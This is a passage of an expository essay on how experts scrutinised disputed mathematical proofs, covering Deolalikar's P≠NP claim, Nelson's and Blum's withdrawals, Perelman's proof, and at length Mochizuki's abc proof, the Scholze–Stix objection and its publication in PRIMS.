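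The deadline passed without either. In mid-September Lipton, in *An Update On Vinay Deolalikar's "Proof"* (2010), reported that the draft was growing and might reach 200 to 300 pages. A reader added that, according to Immerman, Deolalikar had sent a revised version to a journal. Deolalikar wrote on his website that he had fixed all the issues and would post the final version after hearing from the journal. Another reader noticed that he had removed every copy of the paper from the web and left only a summary.

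The outcome of that submission never became public. No journal appears to have published the paper, which would explain why there seems to be no formal retraction. Only Deolalikar could withdraw the claim, and he does not appear to have conceded that the proof fails. The specialists had reached a clear verdict, but nobody was responsible for recording it, so someone who comes across the claim today has to find the old blog posts to learn what was wrong with it.

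### Nelson and Blum: two quick withdrawals

Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, conceded within days. In September 2011 he announced a proof that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, is inconsistent. Inconsistent axioms lead to a contradiction, from which one can prove anything, including 1 = 2. On 27 September the mathematician John Baez opened a discussion on his blog with *The Inconsistency of Arithmetic* (2011). Digitopoly's *Online science and the speed of review* (2011) describes how Tao raised an objection on the social network Google+, Nelson answered it on Baez's blog, and after a few more exchanges Nelson withdrew the claim on 1 October.

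In *inconsistency of P* (2011), a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Nelson credited Tao and Daniel Tausk with independently finding the error in his argument. Part of the argument used a machine that searches for a proof of a certain statement, and Nelson needed it to find a proof of low complexity. Such a proof existed under his assumption, but the machine might find a shorter one first, and nothing limited how complex that one could be.

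Two days later the philosopher Panu Raatikainen questioned whether this was the real mistake. In *inconsistency of P* (2011), he wrote that several of Tao and Tausk's statements about a theorem Nelson used seemed to him plainly false, though he added that he might not have understood the later steps of the argument. By then Nelson had accepted the objection, which ended the matter more effectively than further technical debate would have. But according to his widow's introduction to *Inconsistency of Primitive Recursive Arithmetic* (2015), Nelson went back to work on the idea the next day and by March 2013 was confident that he had corrected the error.

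In August 2017, Norbert Blum of the University of Bonn claimed a proof of P ≠ NP. He worked with circuits, networks of simple gates that compute "and", "or" and "not". Some questions can be answered without "not" gates. For example, a circuit can check whether at least two of three switches are on by computing (x and y) or (x and z) or (y and z). Turning on another switch can never change the answer from yes to no, so this function is called monotone. In the 1980s researchers proved that for some monotone functions, circuits without "not" gates must be enormous. Blum claimed that whenever a certain method proves such a lower bound on circuit size, the same bound holds for circuits with "not" gates, which would imply P ≠ NP.

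As with XORSAT in 2010, an easy problem exposed the mistake. Éva Tardos had constructed a monotone function that ordinary circuits can compute efficiently, although the method proves that circuits without "not" gates must be enormous. If Blum were right, ordinary circuits for this function would have to be enormous too. The counterexample showed that there was an error but not where it was. The pseudonymous commenter vloodin, who had also examined Deolalikar's paper seven years earlier, located it on 18 August in the comments on *On the Edge of Eclipses and P=NP* (2017), a post on Lipton's blog, Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP.

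Aaronson (2017), in *HTTPS / Kurtz / eclipse / Charlottesville / Blum / P vs. NP*, declined to bet again because his first offer had not stopped people from asking his opinion. He predicted that Blum's proof would be refuted by the end of the week, and by about that Friday the experts agreed that it had been. On 30 August Blum posted a new version with the comment "The proof is wrong", and by 18 October he had published an explanation. He later rewrote the paper, and in the 2020 version of *On the Approximation Method and the P versus NP Problem* he gave evidence that the approximation method alone cannot prove even a much weaker bound for circuits with "not" gates.

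Both cases suggest that the speed of 2010 was not a fluke. They also shared most of the 2010 case's features, including a famous question and a respected author. Blum had held the record for a related circuit bound for more than 30 years. Tao helped check both Deolalikar's and Nelson's work, and vloodin helped check both Deolalikar's and Blum's, so the three successes depended partly on the same few people.

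### Perelman: checking a correct proof

All three of those proofs were wrong, and refuting a proof takes only one bad step or one counterexample, whereas confirming it requires checking every step that matters. Grigori Perelman posted three preprints in 2002 and 2003, about 70 pages in all, that contained a proof of the Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is, roughly, that a finite three-dimensional space without edges is topologically a sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Perelman never submitted the preprints to a journal.

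Specialists took about three years to satisfy themselves that Perelman's proof was complete. He had written very concisely, and three teams produced detailed accounts, each several times as long as his preprints. The Clay Mathematics Institute awarded him its prize in 2010, and he declined it. So experts can accept a proof even if no journal has accepted the author's own text, although at least one of the detailed accounts was later refereed. A reader of Neylon's post remembered the process as "fractured, prolonged, and bitter" and contrasted it with the cooperation over Deolalikar's paper. But much of the difference in time would have remained even if people had cooperated well, because Perelman's proof had no fatal flaw that would have let them stop early.

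### Most claimed proofs get no readers

Deolalikar, Nelson, Blum and Perelman all had the attention of experts, which most people who claim a proof do not get. In 2010 a commenter on Computational Complexity pointed to a list of 59 other claims to have settled P versus NP and asked which of them deserved the same scrutiny. By 2017 the number of failed attempts had passed 100, according to The Register's *P≠NP proof fails, Bonn boffin admits* (2017).

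Gasarch's explanation of why people took Deolalikar seriously has little to do with whether the proof was correct. The paper was long, used familiar notation and came from a respectable researcher. It had few of the usual signs of a crank's work, and it argued for the answer most experts expected. It was also on Slashdot and Lipton's blog, and people took it seriously partly because others already did. Aaronson advised readers to ignore an author's credentials, since mathematicians have made catastrophic mistakes by relying on them. But credentials helped all four authors find readers.

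This creates a selection effect. Suppose 100 flawed proofs appear online, and experts read five of them and find the flaw every time. Anyone who studies only those five will conclude that public scrutiny never fails, even though the other 95 are just as wrong and nobody has objected to them. The well-known cases are good evidence that experts can find flaws once they start reading a proof, but they provide almost no evidence of how likely experts are to start.

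Even a claim that experts have heard of can remain unsettled. Lew Gordeev and Edward Hermann Haeusler posted a claimed proof that NP = PSPACE, which would mean that every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory has solutions that are quick to check. Somebody predicted that specialists would settle the matter within two or three months. *Gordeev and NP = PSPACE again*, a 2019 message on the mailing list where Nelson had withdrawn his claim, noted that the preprint was still online. Gordeev and Haeusler had recently published a related paper in *Studia Logica*, but it did not claim to prove NP = PSPACE.

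## 2012 to 2018: Mochizuki's proof of abc and the Scholze–Stix objection

Like Deolalikar's paper, Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture attracted experts because it addressed a famous problem and they took its author seriously. Many number theorists began reading it as soon as it appeared, but about six years passed before anyone published a detailed objection to its central step. Mochizuki has never accepted that objection.

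### The abc conjecture

The conjecture, which David Masser and Joseph Oesterlé proposed in 1985, concerns equations a + b = c between positive whole numbers with no common factor. It involves the product of the primes that divide a, b or c, with each prime used only once. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and their product is 210, which is ten times c.

The product is nearly always larger than c, but it can be smaller when the three numbers have mostly small, repeated prime factors. In 1 + 8 = 9, for example, where 8 is 2³ and 9 is 3², the product is 2 × 3 = 6. In 5 + 27 = 32, where 27 is 3³ and 32 is 2⁵, the product is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. According to Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018), only seven of the 3,044 triples with a and b between 1 and 100 are exceptions.

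Exceptions are rare, but there are infinitely many. The triple 1 + 80 = 81 has the product 30, and 1 + 728 = 729 has the product 546. Every power of 9 gives another exception, because the number just below it is divisible by 8 and the product counts the factor 2 only once.

The conjecture therefore allows a margin by raising the product to a chosen power greater than 1 before comparing it with c. An exponent of 1.02 is enough to remove the exception 5 + 27 = 32, since 30 to the power 1.02 is about 32.1. For 1 + 8 = 9 the exponent has to be about 1.23. The conjecture is that only finitely many exceptions remain, however close to 1 the chosen exponent is.

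A proof of abc would settle many other questions, because many problems in number theory concern sums of numbers with repeated factors. One example is Fermat's last theorem, that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If there were a solution with no common factor, the product of the distinct primes dividing x, y and z would be at most xyz, which is less than z³. If a strong form of abc were also true, in which c is always less than the square of that product, then zⁿ would be less than z⁶. So n could be at most 5, and mathematicians had dealt with the exponents 3, 4 and 5 by the 1820s. Wiles's proof of the theorem is long and difficult. Number theorists expected abc to be very hard to prove because so much would follow from it.

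### Five hundred pages in a new language

According to Scientific American's *Math Mystery*, Mochizuki quietly posted four papers on his website on 30 August 2012. The papers, the result of over a decade of solitary work, ran to more than 500 pages and set out a framework he called inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). They relied on about 500 more pages of his earlier work, and Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, complained of "a sense of infinite regress".

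Readers also had to learn a new vocabulary. In *A Crisis of Identification*, Roberts (2019) quotes Mochizuki describing the gluing together of "two mutually alien copies of conventional scheme theory" (the standard language of algebraic geometry), and remarks that such phrases do not enlighten even mathematicians. But new terms had not stopped people from reading Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn, who had introduced objects called perfectoid spaces. By the end of 2018, a database of mathematical publications listed 47 papers that used the word "perfectoid". Only three mentioned "Frobenioids", which Mochizuki invented, and he had written all three. Mistakes usually come to light when other people use a result, so Mochizuki's work was also not getting much checking.

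Readers who persisted found pages of definitions, followed by long theorems whose proofs were little more than a statement that the result follows from the definitions. Scholze read roughly through all four papers soon after they appeared. In the two middle papers, he thought the theorems before Corollary 3.12 in the third paper were valid but insubstantial. A corollary is normally a minor consequence of a theorem, but this one is the inequality from which abc is meant to follow. Its proof fills nine pages, while no other proof in those two papers takes more than a few lines. Partway through it, Scholze could no longer follow the logic. He believed the proof was flawed, but he was 24 and assumed that other mathematicians would either reach the same conclusion or find an idea he had missed. He mostly kept his opinion to himself unless asked.

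Science News' *A theorem in limbo shows that QED is not the last word*, written six months after the papers came out, explains that mathematicians often have to persuade one another of complex proofs in person. Mochizuki was reluctant to leave Kyoto. He also called outside experts novices in the mathematics around IUT, "simply not qualified" to give a definite judgment on the basis of their earlier achievements, in a December 2014 progress report quoted in *G+ recovery 5* (2019). Mochizuki can reasonably ask critics to study a theory first. But if only people who have spent years on IUT may judge it, most of the judges will be people who expected it to be right.

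Many number theorists had high hopes for the December 2015 workshop at Oxford, which Ivan Fesenko, Minhyong Kim and Kobi Kremnitzer organised, according to *Oxford Workshop on IUT Theory of Shinichi Mochizuki* (2021). Several of Mochizuki's close associates tried to explain the main ideas there, but Conrad wrote afterwards that a "cloud of fog" had seemed to descend on the audience. Quanta Magazine's *Abc conjecture* summarises the workshop as "optimism mixed with bafflement".

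A ten-day workshop followed in July 2016 at Mochizuki's institute in Kyoto, the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS). RIMS's *Brief report on Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory Summit 2016* says that 15 participants had also been at Oxford and could get through the preliminaries faster. The organisers published participants' warm comments in RIMS's *Feedback on Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory Summit 2016*, where one participant called the proof "very beautiful and fascinating". Yet in late 2017 Matthew Emerton of the University of Chicago wrote that nobody who claimed to understand the arguments had managed to explain them to the many experts who didn't.

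By then several people had become stuck at Corollary 3.12. Within days of publishing his account of the Oxford meeting, Conrad received emails from three mathematicians, including Scholze, who had each followed the papers up to that point. Kim heard the same from Teruhisa Koshikawa, and Jakob Stix of Goethe University Frankfurt had stopped there too. None of them could be sure whether the argument had a gap or only needed a better explanation. Greiffenhagen's referees often faced the same uncertainty, but they could query the author through an editor and expect a clearer version. Scholze had emailed Mochizuki about a different point in May 2015, but the replies did not satisfy him.

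Doubts about Mochizuki's proof stayed mostly private for years. In 2010, by contrast, readers had posted half-formed objections to Deolalikar's paper within hours, and other readers had improved them. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago attributed the reticence to mathematicians' unwillingness to allege a problem when they could not point to a definite error. An outsider would have found little substantive published criticism and might have taken that as a good sign. Fesenko estimated that between 12 and 18 mathematicians had studied the proof in depth and believed it. Conrad had the impression that nobody outside Mochizuki's circle would express confidence in it, even off the record.

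In December 2017, after a premature rumour that a journal had accepted the papers, Calegari complained about the situation on his blog. Scholze responded in the comments that he could not follow the argument for Corollary 3.12 at all after Figure 3.8. He had decided that the discussion had become too much about people's impressions, and that somebody should name the place where the proof became impossible to follow. Roberts reports that Mochizuki's next recorded change to that part of the paper was to delete a stray parenthesis. But Scholze's comment also prompted Shigefumi Mori, a Fields medallist and colleague of Mochizuki's, to offer to help arrange a meeting.

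### Two copies of the same arithmetic

Mochizuki translates each triple a, b, c into an elliptic curve, a curve with a cubic equation. This translation is standard and is also central to Wiles's proof. The usual curve is y² = x(x − a)(x + b), which crosses the x-axis at −b, 0 and a, so the distances between the crossings are a, b and c.

The curve has a height, H, which is roughly the logarithm of c, and a second quantity, D, which is roughly the logarithm of the product of the primes that divide a, b and c. To prove abc, it is enough to show that H is at most slightly larger than D, apart from small errors. For instance, if H is at most 1.1 times D, then c is at most about the product of those primes raised to the power 1.1.

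Project LANA (2026), a group of mathematicians examining IUT with the proof assistant Lean, explains the strategy by noting that if doubling a number increases it by at most 10, the number is at most 10. Similarly, showing that multiplying the height by some factor barely changes it gives an upper limit for the height. For a few special elliptic curves, mathematicians can show this by comparing the curve with a closely related one. Most curves have no suitable related curve, so Mochizuki compares the curve with a second copy of itself.

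Mochizuki has to connect the copies in a way that allows sizes to change, which ordinary arithmetic does not permit. He does this by preserving some of the multiplication and giving up addition. Project LANA illustrates this kind of link with two number systems. One is the whole numbers, including negative ones. The other is the polynomials in T whose coefficients follow the arithmetic of a three-hour clock, so that 1 + 2 = 0. In both systems, everything except 0 is a product of primes, apart from a possible minus sign, and there are infinitely many primes. One can therefore match 2 with T, 3 with T + 1, 5 with T + 2 and so on.

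This link preserves products but not sums. For example, 6 = 2 × 3 corresponds to T × (T + 1), but 1 + 1 is the prime 2 in the whole numbers and −1, which is not prime, in the other system. Anyone who uses the link can transfer facts about common factors, which depend only on multiplication, but has to label the two systems carefully to avoid confusing the 2 on one side with the 2 on the other. As Project LANA warns, the example leaves out important parts of IUT, but it shows why somebody might want copies that look redundant.

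Mochizuki calls his two copies Hodge theaters. Both contain the same elliptic curve and, for each prime at which the curve degenerates, a number q that measures how badly. He also chooses a prime ℓ of at least 5. The classical theta function supplies powers of q with exponents 1, 4, 9 and so on, up to the square of (ℓ − 1)/2. For ℓ = 11, the powers are q, q⁴, q⁹, q¹⁶ and q²⁵. The Θ-link, or theta-link, matches this collection in the first copy with q alone in the second.

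Write Q for the size of q, totalled over the primes and scaled so that H = 11Q/3 when ℓ = 11. Sizes are logarithms, so q⁴ has size 4Q, q⁹ has size 9Q, and the average size of the five powers is

(1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25)/5 × Q = 11Q

The link therefore joins something of average size 11Q to something of size Q, like laying two rulers side by side with the 11 of one against the 1 of the other. This is a contradiction only if we assume that both rulers use the same unit.

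Corollary 3.12 follows a result called Theorem 3.11, in which Mochizuki gives a procedure for describing the powers from the first copy in terms that make sense in the second. The link has discarded information, so the procedure yields a range of possibilities and not an exact answer. In the corollary he compares the volume of that range with the volume of plain q. Scholze and Stix, in *Why abc is still a conjecture* (2018), give an approximation to his inequality, which for ℓ = 11 becomes

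−Q ≤ 3D − 11Q

The signs are negative because, in this kind of measurement, a number counts as small if a high power of the prime divides it. Roughly speaking, the term 3D allows for the procedure's imprecision, and the 3 is the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Adding 11Q to both sides gives 10Q ≤ 3D, so Q is at most 0.3D. Since H = 11Q/3, H is at most 1.1D, which is the kind of bound that abc requires.

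In general, the factor is 1/(1 − 12/(ℓ(ℓ + 1))), so a larger ℓ brings it closer to 1. For ℓ = 101, it is about 1.001. Mochizuki makes ℓ at least as large as the square root of H, so the factor approaches 1 as H grows. The full estimate also contains error terms, but these grow more slowly than H.

The proof depends on Q having a larger coefficient on the right of the inequality than on the left. If the coefficients were equal, Q would cancel and the inequality would not limit c.

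### The objection from Kyoto

Scholze and Stix met Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi in Kyoto on five days between 15 and 20 March 2018. Stix is an expert in anabelian geometry, which IUT relies on. The field studies how far one can reconstruct a curve from an associated group of symmetries. Mochizuki's (2019) *Report on Discussions, Held During the Period March 15* describes the four as two teams. He spent most of the time at the whiteboards explaining the theory while the visitors questioned him. They kept the meeting confidential until it ended.

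Scholze and Stix left convinced that there was no proof. They argued that Mochizuki's reasoning gives only a version of the inequality in Corollary 3.12 without the squares, and that this version is useless. They did not claim that abc, or even the inequality itself, is false.

They began by separating two things that, in their view, Mochizuki does not properly distinguish. One is the concrete collection of powers q, q⁴, q⁹, q¹⁶ and q²⁵, whose average size is 11Q. The other is the abstract object that the link matches with its counterpart in the second copy. The link reduces the whole collection to a single generator, in the sense that 1 generates the counting numbers, without preserving which powers it came from. In the second copy, q alone gives a generator of exactly the same kind. In the natural units, both abstract objects have size Q.

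On the fourth day Scholze and Stix drew a diagram of all the places where sizes occur. Each side of the link has three copies of the real line: one for the abstract object, one for the concrete object and one for the final measurement. The six copies form a circle. Mochizuki's inequality compares a size from one side with a size from the other, so it makes sense only if one can convert units consistently around the whole circle.

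Suppose every conversion uses the natural units. The conversions then agree, but the abstract object on the first side counts as Q instead of 11Q, and the inequality becomes

−Q ≤ 3D − Q

This simplifies to 0 ≤ 3D. D is never negative, so the statement is true of every curve and puts no limit on Q.

If one instead stretches the units on the first side by 11, so that the abstract object has the size of the powers it came from, the conversions disagree. A length of 1 carried round the circle comes back as 11, or as 1/11 in the other direction. Stix compared this with Escher's staircase, which climbs all the way round and ends up below its starting point. On this reading the factor of 11 remains, but the inequality compares quantities in different units.

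The factor grows with ℓ, because the average of the squares is ℓ(ℓ + 1)/12. On the last day, Mochizuki answered that the conversions agree if one allows for the "blurring" that comes with his procedure's imprecision. Scholze and Stix replied in their report that the blurring would then have to cover a factor that grows like ℓ². In the example, a procedure too imprecise to distinguish Q from 11Q could not show that Q is at most 0.3D.

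Scholze and Stix's argument is short and uses little of the theory, so it gave other number theorists something definite to examine. They acknowledged that it simplifies the theory. They treated a Hodge theater as little more than a copy of the original curve, and where the papers have two identical objects, they matched them in the obvious way. They justified part of this with Mochizuki's own theorem that one can recover the curves he uses from their symmetry groups, so they saw nothing to gain from working with the groups instead.

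Scholze and Stix gave several reasons for thinking their simplifications were harmless. Mochizuki had agreed to some of the simplifications and, during the week, had not convinced them that the others were wrong. They were certain that the problem would remain if all the details were restored, but they did not prove this. They also noted that their simplifications make Theorem 3.11 trivial, which may mean that the theorem never had much content or that the simplifications removed it. Kiran Kedlaya, a mathematician in San Diego who had studied the papers in depth, told Quanta Magazine that Scholze and Stix had found "a way that the argument can't possibly work". He said that if the argument was correct, it had to do something much more subtle.

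### Mochizuki's reply

Mochizuki agrees that the simplified theory fails, but he blames the simplification. He writes that anyone can produce a contradiction from a correct argument by treating objects as identical when the argument requires them to be different, and that such a contradiction shows only that the objects are different.

He makes the point with a short piece of algebra. His version uses simpler numbers, but the algebra works equally well with those for ℓ = 11. Let A and B be positive numbers. We can think of A as the size of q in the second copy and B as its size in the first.

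1. The link sets −11B equal to −A.
2. Theorem 3.11 gives −11B ≤ −11A + 3D.
3. Together these give −A ≤ −11A + 3D, so A is at most 0.3D.

This is the bound that abc needs. Suppose a critic insists that A = B because both are sizes of "the same" q. The link then becomes 11A = A, so A = 0, but A was supposed to be positive. The critic's extra assumption caused the contradiction, and the original three lines are unaffected.

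Mochizuki also gives an example in which a harmless-looking identification removes what one wants to measure. One can read the points of a plane as complex numbers in more than one way. In the usual reading, (1, 0) is 1 and (0, 1) is i. In another, (1, 0) is still 1 but (0, 1) is 2i. Both readings give a complete copy of the complex numbers, and the two copies are isomorphic, meaning that one can match them in a way that preserves all their arithmetic. If every point stays where it is, changing from the first reading to the second turns i into 2i, a stretch by a factor of 2 in one direction. Someone who treats both copies as just the complex numbers, and matches i with i, will find no stretch, because that matching leaves out how the two readings fit together on one plane.

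His most specific argument concerns units, which here are numbers that the relevant prime does not divide. The Θ-link carries units across as well as powers of q. Mochizuki argues that matching every unit with itself determines how all the other numbers match, so q⁴ must correspond to q⁴ and not to q. A simplified theory can avoid this clash by separating the powers of q from the units. But the procedure in Theorem 3.11 then no longer applies, because it needs both to belong to the same multiplicative system. Mochizuki keeps them together and allows for every permissible way of matching the units at once. This is one source of the imprecision in his result, and he uses the separate labelled copies to keep track of it. If he is right, Scholze and Stix removed something the theorem needs.

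In the later *Essential Logical Structure of Inter-universal Teichmuller Theory*, Mochizuki calls people who regard the copies as unnecessary the "redundant copies school".

Roberts explains why specialists found this reply frustrating. Mathematicians routinely treat isomorphic objects as interchangeable, and to him the ban on doing so "feels like prohibiting a boxer the use of his fists". But he also describes how Mochizuki could be right. Two objects may be isomorphic only when some of their structure is ignored. The whole numbers and the polynomials in Project LANA's example are interchangeable if one considers only multiplication, but they differ once addition is included. Scholze and Stix might have treated two objects as the same when the ignored structure still mattered. Roberts adds that the proof could have a gap even if their analysis is wrong.

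The algebra and the example of the plane show that a simplification can ruin a sound argument, but not that this one did. The three-line version depends entirely on its second line, which puts sizes from both copies in one inequality. Scholze and Stix did not dispute that the procedure in Theorem 3.11 works, but they wanted to know how, once the units are consistent, it produces an inequality in which the factor of 11 does not cancel.

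Some readers found no answer to the objection in Mochizuki's report. Several commented on *Scholze and Stix on the Mochizuki Proof*, a blog post by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit. A number theorist who had spent about six hours on the documents wrote that Mochizuki never explicitly addresses the distinction between concrete and abstract objects. Another commenter thought Mochizuki could have replied briefly by naming one incorrect identification, but had instead written 41 pages. A third, who claimed no expertise, read him more favourably and pointed to the argument about units as a specific claim about what fails in a simplified model. But this commenter did not know how closely that model resembled the one Scholze and Stix had used, and Mochizuki's reply depends on that.

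Mochizuki also complained about the burden of proof. In *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTCH)* (2018), he objects that Scholze and Stix made very strong assertions and supported them only with vague doubts and no rigorous proofs. Fesenko makes the same criticism in *About the Study of IUT and New IUT Prizes* and singles out the phrase "it seems to us". They are right that Scholze and Stix did not prove that every reading of the argument must fail, but a critic who says that a step does not follow does not have to prove that no repair exists. The author has to show why the step follows and, as Woit argued, convince other experts.

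Supporters also pointed to how much checking had already been done. Mochizuki wrote that colleagues had verified the theory countless times, and Fesenko put the number at 30 or more. A commenter on Woit's blog replied by citing Vladimir Voevodsky's proof of the Milnor conjecture. Mathematicians had discussed it in seminars around the world for six years before Pierre Deligne found an incorrect lemma, which then had to be replaced. Repeated readings are even weaker evidence when most of the readers learned the theory from its author or his associates. Another precedent is more favorable to Mochizuki. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a private scholar in Germany, published a solution to a well-known problem in number theory. Experts thought his obscurely written proof was fatally flawed, but it turned out to be correct.

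The two sides disagreed about how long a fair examination should take. Scholze said that other number theorists could have followed the week's discussions, because the objection is not very technical. Mochizuki said that a week is never enough to understand IUT and that progress normally takes months. He still called the meeting the first detailed mathematical discussion of a negative view of his work. But in *Comments on the Manuscript (2018-08 Version) by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory* (Mochizuki, 2018), he expressed astonishment at one of Scholze and Stix's side remarks and accused them of profound ignorance of elementary material. The number theorist on Woit's blog agreed that the remark was "a bit silly" but pointed out that the objection did not depend on it.

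Both sides' documents became public in September 2018. Woit thought most people would regard the matter as settled in favour of Scholze and Stix, while Kim told Quanta Magazine that he would have to check more carefully before making up his mind. Reciprocity Project's *The Problem With Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory* is by someone who visited Mochizuki several times, attended IUT conferences and eventually agreed with the basic criticisms. In 2026 Project LANA reported an unresolved problem in the passage that Scholze and Stix had disputed. It considers this problem close to their objection but different in several essential respects.

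Woit compared the documents to a referee's report and an author's response, which are not usually made public. He did not see how an editor who had read both could accept the proof.

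## 2018 to 2021: how a journal came to publish the disputed proof

About seventeen months after both sides' documents became public, *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences* (PRIMS) accepted Mochizuki's proof. The journal belongs to the Kyoto institute where he works, and he is its chief editor. The editors do not appear to have published any reply to Scholze and Stix, so other mathematicians do not know how they answered the objection.

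### A submission to the author's own institute

Mochizuki submitted the four papers in August 2012, the month he posted them online, and at first would not say which journal had them. Mochizuki (2021), in *On the Essential Logical Structure of Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory*, explained that he chose PRIMS because he considered it the best qualified journal in the world to referee the papers, and perhaps the only one truly qualified. His reason was that IUT had grown out of the kind of anabelian geometry pioneered by Akio Tamagawa, a colleague at the institute. Fesenko says that 90% of the world's experts in anabelian geometry work in Japan, and points out that Euler and Grothendieck also published some of their best work in their own institutions' journals.

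Mochizuki took no part in the decision. According to Kyoto Shimbun's *Publication of Proof of "ABC Conjecture," Modern Math Challenge* (2020), Tamagawa and Masaki Kashiwara, who is also at the institute, formed a special committee without him. Kashiwara said that Mochizuki had attended none of the board's meetings about the papers, and that PRIMS had published work by board members before.

Mathematicians commonly publish in journals they edit. Scientific American's *Mathematical Proof That Rocked Number Theory Will Be Published* quotes Hiraku Nakajima, a former member of the PRIMS board, as saying that this breaks no rule if the author stays out of the review. Volker Mehrmann, president of the European Mathematical Society, confirmed that the practice did not breach the society's guidelines. The society publishes PRIMS but does not control its content. Nakajima was not entirely independent,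 however, because Fesenko lists him among the editors who decided to publish Mochizuki's papers.

Mochizuki recused himself, which left the decision to his colleagues. If nine out of ten experts work in Japan, many of the qualified referees probably know him too. Woit suggested that some referees might have feared that rejecting the proof would hurt their careers, but he offered no evidence of this. The shortage of experts explains why referees would be hard to find elsewhere, but not why the editors had to come from the same institute. A journal in another country could have consulted the same specialists and left the decision to people who did not work with Mochizuki.

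In the comments on Woit's *Why the Szpiro Conjecture is Still a Conjecture* (2020), a mathematician using the name OP recalled declining an early invitation to join the team of referees. OP thought the referees would have to check an extremely long and obscure text and then persuade Mochizuki to rewrite much of it. OP advised the editors to reject the papers immediately and reconsider them only after a complete rewrite. The story is pseudonymous and can't be checked, but it matches what other readers said about the papers. It also suggests a selection effect. If experts who find a paper unreadable refuse to referee it, the editors are left with people who have more patience for it and may be more inclined to believe it.

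### The announcement

In December 2017, a rumour first spread that the journal had accepted the proof. Woit's *Latest on abc* (2017) warned that publication would be "historically unparalleled", because most experts who had looked into the proof had been unable to understand it. Woit later traced the rumour to an email from Fesenko. The editors denied the rumour, but it prompted Scholze to publicly describe his difficulty with the proof. Woit thought that without the rumour, much of the debate before publication would have stayed private.

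PRIMS accepted the papers on 5 February 2020. Kashiwara and Tamagawa announced the decision at a press conference in Kyoto on 3 April, which Mochizuki did not attend. *Genius triumphs*, a press report of the event, reports that Tamagawa said Mochizuki had proved abc with a "totally new, innovative theory". Tamagawa also said that the proof had not fundamentally changed in response to Scholze and Stix, although the published version would include some comments about their criticism.

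Few experts outside the institute seem to have changed their minds. Scholze told Nature that his judgment had not changed, and Kedlaya saw little change in the community's opinion since 2018. Mehrmann said that if the editors had "waved away these criticisms" and published without major revisions, it would reflect badly on them and on Mochizuki. An anonymous mathematician was more sympathetic and asked what chance a single referee would have when the best mathematicians had failed to understand the proof.

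### Two weeks on Woit's blog

Lipton's *Not As Easy As ABC* (2020) commented briefly on the problem and on how to tell whether a proof is in trouble. This time the detailed discussion took place on another blog, in the comments on Woit's *Latest on abc* (2020). Scholze joined on 6 April. The other participants included Roberts, the number theorist Taylor Dupuy, and two people using the names W and UF. Mochizuki did not take part.

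Scholze now went further than he and Stix had in 2018, writing that nothing like Mochizuki's method could work. He argued that Mochizuki's own theorem about recovering curves from their symmetry groups means that replacing the curves with groups cannot create new possibilities. He asked defenders to name one diagram in which the different routes agree only if one keeps the copies separate. He said Mochizuki had been unable to name one during their week in Kyoto.

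A recent preprint by the mathematician Kirti Joshi had seemed to contradict Scholze. Joshi claimed that different curves could have the same symmetry group, and described an example as "well-known to everyone at RIMS", Mochizuki's institute. Scholze admitted that if this were true, he could see how Mochizuki's strategy might have some chance. He emailed Joshi, who checked with Mochizuki and withdrew the claim.

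Dupuy, who argued most persistently against Scholze, objected that nobody had proved the theorem for every curve of the general type. Within an hour W answered that Mochizuki had proved it for the special type that IUT uses, and about half an hour later another reader corrected W's reference. Dupuy accepted that most of the curves were of that type but still thought the groups might have some other use. He argued that one of two equivalent descriptions is often more useful than the other. Scholze agreed in general but replied that someone then has to show what the more useful description makes possible.

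UF tried to explain why the copies had to stay separate. One part of IUT links two number systems by a logarithm, which turns products into sums, so that log(2 × 3) = log 2 + log 3. Such a link cannot preserve both addition and multiplication. UF argued that if one also treats the symmetry groups on the two sides as the same group, part of the combined system gets two incompatible kinds of arithmetic. According to UF, Mochizuki avoids this by leaving open how the groups match. Scholze replied that every permitted way of matching the groups only replaces a number system with an identical copy, and a logarithm between identical copies still does not preserve the arithmetic. So leaving the choice open would not solve the problem UF had described.

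In his last long comment, Dupuy took Scholze and Stix to have derived a contradiction from two assumptions, that one may identify the copies and that one may fix the units on both sides at once. He calculated that the second assumption amounts to setting ℓ(ℓ + 1)/12 equal to 1, which for ℓ = 11 means that 11 = 1. Because Mochizuki rejects both assumptions, Dupuy concluded that no one had proved that the method fails, and that the Scholze–Stix report was not a reason to reject the papers.

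Dupuy had found a real limit to the objection, but he did not claim that Mochizuki had a proof. He regarded the papers as a programme for proving abc, and he treated the inequality in Corollary 3.12 as a conjecture until he could verify it himself. He also wrote that Mochizuki's questionable style was grounds for rejecting a paper, though it did not disqualify the proof. But he thought five excellent referees might have understood the whole argument, and he wanted to see the printed version.

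W suggested a way for someone who could not follow the mathematics to weigh the evidence. If all we know is that mathematician B says mathematician A's formula is wrong, either could be right. But suppose A's terminology makes mistakes more likely, B found the error by removing that terminology, and A refuses to change it and says that it prevents mistakes. Each of these facts makes it more likely that A is wrong. W later admitted that this might not be a completely fair account of what Mochizuki had said about his terminology. The argument is useful to outsiders, but it relies on someone with some expertise having correctly judged that the terminology causes mistakes.

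Woit edited the mathematical comments from 6 to 19 April into a single document and sent it to the PRIMS editors. They acknowledged receiving it and went ahead with publication. Woit wrote that the editors had judged the proof correct and complete. When the mathematician Timothy Chow asked whether those were the editors' own words, Woit said he had inferred it from their decision to publish. The inference is reasonable, because Tamagawa had told the press that Mochizuki had proved the conjecture.

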